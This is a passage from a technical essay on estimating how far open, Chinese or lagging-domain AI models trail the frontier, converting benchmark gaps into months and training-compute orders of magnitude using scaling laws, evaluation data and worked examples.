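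Division is still useful when the leader's early scores are missing, or for converting between published figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's software tasks. Closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, so the lag is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings, and closed models can handle tasks about 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as long. Mozilla also lists an ECI gap of five points on 1 September 2026. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap is a lag of 4.3 months, almost the same as on METR's tasks.

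The two methods seem to give different lags for Epoch AI's May 2026 figures. The average gap was eight points, which at 14 points a year is about seven months, but Epoch AI reported a lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defined catching up. It resampled its benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as level with an earlier closed model if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

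At 14 points a year, two months of progress is 2.3 points, so closed models in effect counted as matched under the test while still a couple of points ahead. The remaining difference between six months and seven is small enough to be mostly rounding.

The 5% rule counts the follower as behind only when a closed model is significantly better, so noisier scores shorten the estimated lag. If the scores were so noisy that no closed model was ever significantly better, the estimate would be zero. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scored 128 on the ECI, against 130 for the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI counted the two as level. Raschka, who allowed no margin, put the same model 71 days behind. Four months is therefore closer to a lower bound for early 2026, and six months is the better single estimate.

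Education researchers also divide by yearly progress when they express a programme's effect on test scores as "years of learning". *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics* (Baird and Pane, 2019) compared this method with three others and concluded that it was the worst. One problem is that pupils' yearly progress changes with age. In an invented example, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations is three months of learning for young children who improve by 0.4 a year, but two years for teenagers who improve by 0.05.

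Estimates of the rate of AI progress also change, which changes any lag calculated from them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK's AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons at 80% reliability was 4.7 months. A model with a quarter of the leader's horizon is two doublings behind, which is a lag of 16 months using the November estimate and just over nine months using the February one.

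### How score errors become errors in months

Suppose the follower's true score is y, but noise in the test gives it y + e. The analyst then looks up the wrong level on the leader's curve. If the leader was gaining s points a year around that level, it reached y + e about e / s years after y, and the estimated lag is too short by that amount. In general,

lag error ≈ score error / slope,

where the slope is the leader's pace at the time of the match, which may differ from its pace today.

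The same score error therefore causes a much larger error in the estimated lag on a test where the leader is barely improving. On Epoch AI's furniture-assembly benchmark, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months, or 5.2 points a month. The test uses 60 photos. If each counts as one question, a model with an expected score of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which equals 1.2 months of lag. If the leader gained half a point a month, the same error would equal 13 months of lag.

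METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This interval converts to months in the same way, using doublings instead of points. The upper end is 4.2 times the estimate, or 2.1 doublings above it, and the lower end is 1.4 doublings below it. At 4.3 months per doubling, the model's true position on the software trend could be anywhere from six months behind the estimate to nine months ahead of it. At seven months per doubling, the range is from 10 months behind to 15 months ahead.

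That interval was unusually wide because METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the model. METR says its intervals have historically extended a factor of about two in each direction, which is one doubling. Errors are also somewhat smaller when two models are compared on the same tasks, because a task set that happens to be too easy raises both models' horizons.

Two domains have different tasks, so this protection disappears. If σ_A and σ_B are the errors in the two domains' scores and they are independent, then

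lag error ≈ √(σ_A² + σ_B²) / s.

If each domain's estimate is uncertain by one doubling either way, and a doubling takes 4.3 months, the lag is uncertain by about six months in either direction. The two-year lag that METR estimated for computer use in 2025 would then be between a year and a half and two and a half years, even if two minutes of computer use is equivalent to two minutes of programming.

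The error rule also does not account for the steps in the leader's curve. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points higher, the first closed model to match or beat it would have been a December 2025 model instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag would have been less than a month shorter. If it had scored two points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, and its lag would have been more than three months longer. At 14 points a year, the rule gives a change of 1.7 months either way. A safer method is to draw many plausible sets of scores, find the crossing dates in each, and report the spread of the resulting lags.

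### How much the choice of tests matters

None of these calculations include the error from the choice of benchmarks, which can be much larger. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself had reported, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

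Statistical noise cannot explain this difference. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 points (95% interval ±28) and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would shift the lag by about half a month, whereas changing the tests shifted it by six months.

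CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly. On three school-level mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% to 97%, within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Researchers found a similar pattern in 2026 across 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open model crossed each one. This gave about 110 lags. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers of open models train more heavily for the public tests or fail to remove the questions from their training data.

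The private tests may also exaggerate the lag. Testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and technical faults at those companies can lower scores. The private benchmarks also covered different skills from the public ones, and included all three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning. The researchers had too few benchmarks to separate the effect of privacy from that of the domain.

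Cybersecurity has some of the most detailed comparisons. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, and on longer simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a closed model four months older. On the simulated attacks, it did about as well as one almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

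CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Counting from those models' release dates gives a lag of about six months overall and about four months in cybersecurity. The table below compares the estimates for the two open models.

| Months behind closed models | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
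| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 | 4 |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | More than 7 | Almost 7 |
| Cybersecurity overall (CAISI) | – | 4 |
| All domains (CAISI) | 8 | 6 |

Which of the two models lags further also depends on the evaluation. GLM-5.2 has the longer lag on the Artificial Analysis index, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has the longer one in CAISI's tests.

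These differences make it hard to tell in which domains open models are furthest behind. CAISI tested one open model and found it closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, with a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, compared with four months on the general index. CAISI's comparison is the better guide because the evaluator, model and date are the same, whereas Epoch AI's two figures cover different dates and its general lag would be six months under the strict rule. But CAISI's result may not hold for other open models.

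### Late tests, saturated tests and unreleased models

A frontier curve can include only models that someone has tested. In October 2025, the best open model with an ECI score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI warned that the lag probably looked too long because several newer open models did not yet have enough test results. By May 2026, Epoch AI had scored a Qwen model that Alibaba released in July 2025, and it was 3.6 points above DeepSeek-R1. At 14 points a year, leaving that model out had made the lag look about three months longer from its release until October.

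This correction was possible because Epoch AI dates a score by the model's release, not by when it was tested. Evaluators can also run a new benchmark on old models, but only if the developers still offer them. If the model that first reached a level is no longer available, the curve will show that level being reached later than it was.

In the 17-benchmark comparison, the researchers dropped a threshold if an untested model had probably crossed it first. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make the initial judgements and overruled it where they thought it was too cautious.

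Testing more models also raises a frontier curve. The first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, and testing more models gives a group more chances at a lucky score. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, which makes closed models' crossing dates earlier and the measured lag of open models longer. A measured lag between domains would have the same bias if evaluators ran many more models on software tests than on computer-use tests.

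On saturated tests, small differences in procedure can affect scores more than differences between models do. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, all five models compared scored between 95% and 100% on the three mathematics contests. GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without a custom prompt that Z.ai supplied. The leader's score has little room to rise, so its slope is close to zero, and by the error rule even a one-point error in a score could change the estimated lag by many months.

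One remedy is to change tests as models improve. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* uses a different set of benchmarks for each era and scores the best result on each as 100. By this method, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven and a half months after GPT-4o came out. yaroslavvb, who applied one modern index to all years, matched DeepSeek V3 to an older model, Claude 3 Opus, and got a lag of 9.8 months. Tests from a given era distinguish that era's models better, but each change of tests requires a new link between the scales.

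Unreleased models mainly affect the leader's dates. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their best models. The public record probably understates how far ahead closed developers are. Unreleased models distort a lag between two domains less. If the same general-purpose models set the records in both domains, and developers always wait three months before release, both crossing dates are recorded three months late and the lag stays the same.

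A model's release date can be ambiguous. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so its lag as an open model could be 11 days longer than its lag as a Chinese model.

### Levels the follower has not reached

When only the leader has passed a given level, the time since it did so is the minimum lag, and that minimum grows every day until the follower passes the level too. When Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models, no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In the May 2026 version of the index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scores 148.2, above o3's 147.3. The lag at o3's level was therefore about nine months.

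Even that number depends on the version of the index. In the earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below o3. After Epoch AI added data and refitted the index, the gap was 0.8 points. Under the one-point margin used for the Chinese–American comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have caught up with o3 on 1 December 2025, seven and a half months after o3's release.

Leaving out levels that the follower has not reached makes the average lag too short. Suppose the leader has passed five levels. The follower reached three of them after four, five and six months, and has not reached the other two after seven and nine months. The average of the completed lags is five months. If the follower reached the remaining two levels today, the average of all five would be 6.2 months, so the true average is higher. But the median of all five is already known to be six months, because both unfinished lags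 are longer than that. When the follower has reached more than half of the levels, the median is often the better summary.

A lag estimated from past results can miss large recent advances. In cybersecurity, AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, based on open models that matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI stresses that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

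*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, up from 11 for GLM-5.2, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The steps differ in difficulty, so the 11.5-step gap can't be converted to years by dividing it by a yearly rate of progress. The lag at step 28.5 can be measured only once an open model reaches that average.

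Extending a trend in past lags is a risky way to fill in such missing dates. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag of open models on an Artificial Analysis index. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

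## Lags in training compute from scaling laws that link benchmarks

A lag in months partly reflects how fast developers scaled up their models and when they released them, whereas a lag in training compute doesn't use release dates. The most direct way to measure a compute lag is to plot scores against training compute for both domains and compare the amounts of compute at which the two curves cross a chosen threshold.

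### Thresholds in early language models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected such thresholds for the language models of the time. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on an emergent task stay close to random guessing up to some amount of compute and then rise well above it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models reached that point at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP for adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, and at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for MMLU, the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The lag of MMLU behind arithmetic is therefore

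log10(3.1 × 10²³) − log10(2.3 × 10²²) ≈ 1.1 orders of magnitude.

This number is imprecise because the GPT-3 series had no model between those two amounts of compute, so the true threshold for MMLU could lie anywhere in between. Thresholds also differ between model families. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP for arithmetic, 0.6 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues warn that better training data can also lower an ability's threshold.

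If even the largest model fails a benchmark, the data give only a minimum for the lag. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a major change in design. The estimate of the test's lag behind arithmetic therefore went from more than 1.1 orders of magnitude in 2020 to about 2.0 with PaLM's result.

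Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that scores jump sharply on tests that accept only a completely correct answer, while the probability that models assign to the correct text improves smoothly. Wei and colleagues found that on six tasks, small models were already improving by this finer measure while their scores stayed near chance. They did not think scoring was the whole explanation, because classification tasks with one-word answers also showed jumps.

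Strict scoring can create a compute lag between two tests of the same skill. In an invented example, test A has one-step questions, and test B has five-step questions that are marked correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p scores p on A and p⁵ on B, so it reaches 50% on A when p is 50% and 50% on B when p is 87%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of p, reaching 50% on B takes 0.95 orders of magnitude more compute than reaching 50% on A.

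### How observational scaling laws work

A single model family rarely has more than about five models, too few to draw a reliable curve. Pooling families gives many more points, but some families get much more out of their compute than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a way to pool families despite this difference. They call their laws observational because the laws are based on existing models, with no new training.

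Ruan and colleagues used data on 77 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. The models belong to 21 families, such as Llama-2, which has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They estimated training compute as 6 × N × D where developers had published the figures. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. They scored the models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The method has four steps.

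1. **Reduce the scores to a few numbers.** Principal component analysis condenses the eight scores into a few weighted sums. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Each model m now has three numbers, S_m.

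2. **Relate these numbers to compute within each family.** For a model in family f with training compute C_m,

   S_m ≈ θ_f · log10 C_m + ν_f.

Here θ_f is what the family gains from ten times as much compute, and ν_f is its starting point. For the first component, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family that had comparable training recipes. The line fit the other two components less closely.

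3. **Link the numbers to a target benchmark.** The expected score Y_m on the target is

   Y_m ≈ σ(P_m), where P_m = β · S_m + α.

The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the ECI and the time-horizon method. The weights β and the constant α are the same for all families, so every model helps to fit them, including models whose compute is secret.

4. **Express the result in one family's compute.** Within a reference family f, P_m rises in a straight line with log compute, P_m = w_f · log10 C_m + b_f. Solving for compute gives

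   log10 C̄_m,f = (P_m − b_f) / w_f.

Ruan and colleagues call C̄_m,f the "f-equivalent FLOPs" of model m, meaning the compute that family f would need to match m on the target benchmark. They use Llama-2 as the reference family.

A single benchmark can illustrate a lag in training compute. Microsoft trained its small model phi-2 with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and it scores 57.9% on MMLU. In Meta's original Llama family, the 13-billion-parameter model scores 47.6% and the next size up scores 58.5%. Interpolating between these two models suggests that a Llama model would need about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP to match phi-2, or 11 times what Microsoft used. Part of phi-2's advantage comes from training on text written by other models, because the estimate excludes the compute used to write it.

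Ruan and colleagues tested the method mainly by using weak models to predict the scores of strong ones. They fitted the curves on the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic they lowered the limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the models used for fitting already had close to perfect scores. Several tasks from the emergence literature followed smooth S-curves, and the predictions had much smaller errors than predictions from raw compute. In a separate test on tasks that require many actions in a row, models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict GPT-4's score.

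They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Most of the forecasts held up well. The weakest were for school mathematics problems answered without written reasoning, where the forecasts followed the general trend but were somewhat off.

### From two fitted curves to a lag

Ruan and colleagues do not calculate lags between benchmarks, but their curves contain everything the calculation needs. Suppose the fitted curves for domains A and B in the same reference family are

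logit(score) = w_A · log10 C + b_A and logit(score) = w_B · log10 C + b_B,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) is the inverse of σ, also called the log-odds. Solving each equation for compute at a score x and subtracting gives

compute lag at x = (logit(x) − b_B) / w_B − (logit(x) − b_A) / w_A.

As an invented example, let domain A follow logit(score) = 2 · log10 C − 44 and domain B follow logit(score) = 1 · log10 C − 23.5.

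| Score | log10 C for A | log10 C for B | Compute lag (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3 | 22.1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 22.0 | 23.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 22.7 | 24.9 | 2.2 |

The lag here is 1.5 + 0.5 · logit(x) orders of magnitude, where x is the score, so it grows as the score rises. The lag is zero at a score of 4.7%, and domain B is ahead at lower scores. The lag would be the same at every score only if the two domains' curves had the same slope.

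The same calculation works on Ruan and colleagues' published forecast curves. The next table shows the compute, as log10 of Llama-2 FLOP, at which each curve reaches three scores. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The model answers directly in one version and writes out its reasoning first in the other (chain-of-thought prompting).

| Task | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 22.37 | 22.62 | 22.87 |
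| Two-digit multiplication | 22.38 | 23.00 | 23.63 |
| GSM8K with written reasoning | 23.03 | 23.71 | 24.39 |
| Unscrambling words | 23.36 | 24.06 | 24.75 |
| Questions in Persian | 24.04 | 24.63 | 25.23 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 24.10 | 25.38 | 26.65 |

Multiplication reaches 20% at the same training compute as subtraction but needs 0.8 orders of magnitude more to reach 80%. The Persian questions need two orders of magnitude more compute than subtraction to reach 50%. Wei and colleagues had reported that arithmetic, word unscrambling and Persian questions all emerged at around the same model size. They looked at the point where scores rise above chance, which is well below 50%, and they had few models.

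The two versions of GSM8K give the cleanest comparison because their questions are identical. Answering directly lags answering with written reasoning by 1.1 orders of magnitude in training compute at 20%, 1.7 at 50% and 2.3 at 80%.

The last of these lags is mostly extrapolated. Meta trained the largest Llama-2 with 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 23.92 on the table's scale. Models from stronger families extend the data somewhat further, but the curve for direct answers reaches 50% at 28 times the compute of the largest Llama-2 and 80% at more than 500 times. Only the lag at 20% is near the range that the reference family covers. The curve for direct answers also produced the worst forecasts for newer models.

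A similar calculation compares a model with a reference model family in each domain, which doesn't give the lag between domains. Suppose a model matches a Llama-2 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on a mathematics test, but only one trained with 10²³ FLOP on a computer-use test. Relative to Llama-2, the model is one order of magnitude weaker at computer use than at mathematics. But if Llama-2 itself was far worse at computer use than at mathematics, the result omits that weakness. Epoch AI's domain indices also omit weaknesses that all models share.

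### Correlations between benchmarks

These mappings work only if scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and programming. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore almost as informative about its rank on a benchmark from another category as on one from the same category.

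These correlations probably overstate how well one benchmark predicts another among today's models. Some of the tests cover models from 2019 to 2025, and a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common.

A high correlation between scores in two domains is evidence that one can be mapped to the other, but it doesn't measure the size of the lag. Even if reaching a given score took a thousand times as much training compute in computer use as in mathematics, models could still rank in the same order in both domains, giving a rank correlation of 1.

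### Why the lag depends on the model family

If models had only one underlying capability, and reached the chosen score at capability S_A in domain A and S_B in domain B, the lag in family f would be (S_B − S_A) / θ_f. The family's starting point ν_f cancels out, so a family that is uniformly more efficient than another has the same lag. But a family that gains twice as much capability from each tenfold increase in compute has half the lag.

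With several capabilities, even the sign of the lag can differ between model families. The scores that Ruan and colleagues collected show this for MMLU and HumanEval, a programming test. The table below gives the compute lag of HumanEval behind MMLU in three families, interpolated between model sizes. The middle column uses a threshold of 44% on both tests. The right-hand column corrects for guessing by matching 44% on MMLU with 25% on HumanEval. Random answers earn 25% on MMLU and nothing on HumanEval, so 44% on MMLU is about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score.

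| Family | Lag at 44% on both tests (OOM) | Lag after correcting for guessing (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (general) | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Phi (mostly textbook-style text) | 0.8 | HumanEval ahead |
| CodeLlama (extra training on code) | About 0 | HumanEval ahead by at least 0.5 |

Correcting for guessing reduces the compute lag in Qwen1.5 by more than an order of magnitude. It makes the scores more comparable, but it doesn't show that solving a quarter of HumanEval takes as much skill as getting a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score on MMLU. Scaling laws don't solve this problem of finding equal levels on different benchmarks.

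The differences between the rows come from training data. CodeLlama's developers used a larger share of their training compute on code than Qwen1.5's developers did, so programming appears to require less compute in the CodeLlama family. Neither row gives the true lag between programming and general knowledge. An analyst who wants a lag for AI as a whole should probably use a general-purpose family and report at least one other for comparison.

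In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of training data in a controlled experiment. They trained 255 small models of one design, 85 on each of three text collections, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP per model. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts the correct answers, on different parts of MMLU. Assuming that loss E falls as a power law in training compute C, E = αC^(−β), they modelled the ratio of two domains' losses as another power law in C. The sign of its exponent shows whether the gap narrows or widens as compute increases.

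On Nemotron-CC, one of the collections, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 in science and mathematics and from 3.16 to 1.61 in the humanities as training compute rose from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. On power laws drawn through these points, the humanities reach a loss of 2.45 at 10^18.75 FLOP, a lag of 0.75 orders of magnitude behind science and mathematics. At a loss of 1.61, the lag is only 0.14 orders of magnitude. If both trends continued, the humanities would have the lower loss above about 10^20.3 FLOP, but these models are far too small to show whether that happens. Their largest compute budget is a five-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

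The choice of training text changed how quickly the gap closed. On both Nemotron-CC and a second web collection, DCLM, the humanities began 21% behind science and mathematics. At 10²⁰ FLOP, they were 4% behind on Nemotron-CC and 12% behind on DCLM. Two developers with the same compute and model design could therefore measure quite different lags if they trained on different text.

The variation is even larger among real models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. They related the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer. The most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, each needed roughly one-sixtieth as much compute as small developers to reach a given score.

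Models from the same developer differed almost as much. After allowing for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th (1.6 orders of magnitude). On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the factor was 186 (2.3 orders of magnitude). An analyst who estimates the threshold in each domain from a single model could therefore find a lag of this size where none exists. Using the same models for both domains removes the effect of efficiency common to both, but not the effect of specialisation in one. Mertens and colleagues suspect such specialisation in mathematics.

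Their results also show that the slope varies with model size. Among major developers, ten times as much compute added 1.10 to the log-odds for smaller models but 0.47 for larger ones. A gap of 1 in log-odds thus corresponds to 0.9 orders of magnitude of compute among smaller models and 2.1 among larger ones. Fitting one straight line to both groups would understate how much compute a lagging domain needs to catch up at the top of the range.

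At the frontier, however, differences in efficiency mattered less. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold in their data. This suggests that compute thresholds are more meaningful for record-setting models than for small ones. Their compute figures for large closed models come from outside estimates, but the main conclusions held when they excluded those models.

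Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, handle family differences in another way. They criticise Ruan and colleagues for giving every combination of family and benchmark its own scaling coefficient, which they say leads to poor fit and weak predictions. In their version, a model's level in each skill is

skill = family's strength in that skill + an effect of model size and training data that is the same for all families.

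If each of two benchmarks depends on a single skill, a family that is unusually strong in domain A has a longer lag in domain B by the same number of orders of magnitude at every score. The lag then has one part that applies to AI in general and one that is specific to the family. Cai and colleagues fitted the model to 12 benchmarks and hundreds of models, and found that separate patterns for each skill described the data better than one overall law. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) also bases its scaling laws on skills that several benchmarks share, because a single law is hard to fit to all families.

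### Gains that need no extra pretraining

A model's score also depends on what happens after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Developers tune the model further, and users can let it reason for longer or look things up. Researchers often express the resulting gains as a compute multiplier, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount.

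Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, measured the compute multiplier for retrieval, in which a model searches a collection of documents before it answers. They trained models of five sizes and fitted an S-curve relating MMLU score to training compute. The curve rises from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 94%, the highest score they considered achievable. One model, trained with 7.0 × 10²² FLOP, scored 66.2% alone and 74.1% with retrieval. The curve reaches 74.1% at 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so retrieval raised this model's score as much as using 4.7 times the pretraining compute would have.

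If a technique is worth a factor of M_A in domain A and M_B in domain B, then

new compute lag = old compute lag + log10 M_A − log10 M_B.

Averaged across the five sizes, retrieval helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5.8 in science and mathematics and by 2.4 in the humanities. It therefore set the humanities back by 0.37 orders of magnitude relative to science and mathematics, though the models' training had not changed. Fang and colleagues had expected retrieval to help most with recalling facts, and were surprised that it helped more in science and mathematics.

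Training models to reason at length has had a larger effect. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that, on science questions and mathematics problems, this training was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute for early reasoning models. If it was equivalent to only a twofold increase in some other domain, that domain would have fallen a further 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute behind mathematics.

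These multipliers vary with training compute. For retrieval, the multiplier on MMLU as a whole was 7.2 for a model trained with 1.9 × 10²² FLOP and 2.9 for one trained with 7.3 × 10²³. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the multiplier as a function of compute and notes that it can seem to grow over time simply because researchers measure it at ever larger scales. Multipliers used to adjust a lag should be measured close to the level at which the domains are compared.

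Such gains are now large enough that a more capable model may have used less training compute than a weaker one. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their main analysis because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. For current models, a curve based only on pretraining compute would mix the effects of scale and later training. The safest comparisons use models with the same kind of later training and reasoning budget, or base models alone.

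### How reliable the curves are

The calculation assumes that both domains follow an S-curve in log compute, but many tasks follow no simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task performance relates to pretraining loss. They found a close fit to the usual law, which is linear after the scores are transformed, in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Their review concerns predictions from loss, whereas Ruan and colleagues predict from other benchmarks, so it doesn't directly refute the observational method. It does undermine the more common approach of predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as traditional.

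*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise reports that some tasks stop improving as models grow and others get worse. If a curve levels off below the chosen score, the lag at that score has no finite value. On 66 tasks, S-shaped laws had an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a neural network trained to predict how scores develop.

As with lags in time, score errors matter most where the curve is flat, such as near the top. For a curve with a slope of 1, such as domain B in the invented example, an error of 3.6 points at a score of 50% changes the compute threshold by about 0.14 orders of magnitude. The change is about 0.2 at 80% and roughly 0.8 at 95%. It is therefore best to compare two domains at scores between about 20% and 80%.

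Knowledge and reasoning may also respond differently to scale. *AI Cartography* (2026) separates the ability common to all benchmarks from what is specific to each. Beyond the common ability, larger models had a strong advantage on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but almost none on GPQA and BBH, which test reasoning. If the same holds for compute, reasoning scores rise more slowly with compute than knowledge scores do, and the compute lag of reasoning behind knowledge grows at higher scores.

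Missing scores are another practical difficulty. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of their table, but most public collections of benchmark results have far larger gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) introduces a method that works from whatever scores a model has and predicts missing results better than observational scaling laws when the data are sparse. It also reports that observational laws better predict the results of a model stronger than any in the data. A compute lag usually requires that kind of prediction, because the lagging domain has often not yet reached the level in question.

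A compute lag is hardest to estimate when small models score zero in a domain, because those zeros give no information about the slope of the curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) addresses this by giving models hints. It tests every model in a family at eleven levels of help, fits one scaling law for score as a function of both compute and hint level, and uses that law to predict scores without hints. With hints, models that would otherwise fail every question get scores that vary with size. An analyst could then estimate a compute lag for a domain where only the largest models have begun to succeed, though the estimate would be a forecast until larger models confirmed it.

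## Converting between years and orders of magnitude of compute

Dividing a compute lag by the speed at which developers move up the compute scale gives a lag in years. Suppose a record-setting model has just reached some level in domain A. With the same methods, a model would need 10^L times as much training compute to reach that level in domain B, so the compute lag is L orders of magnitude (OOM). Developers close this distance partly by training larger models, which adds g_C orders of magnitude a year, and partly by finding better methods, which lower the compute needed for a given level by g_A orders of magnitude a year. Domain B therefore reaches the level after

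years ≈ L / (g_C + g_A).

To convert years into compute, multiply the lag in years by the same sum.

### Effective compute

The sum g_C + g_A is the growth rate of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, which includes better data as well as better algorithms. If a new method needs a third as much compute as an old one, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the old method.

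The formula requires a compute lag measured with fixed methods, such as from the scaling curves of a single model family. Comparing the raw FLOP of two record-setting models from different years gives a smaller lag. In the invented series for domains A and B, the raw gap at a score of 60 is 1.5 orders of magnitude, the lag is three years, and training compute grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

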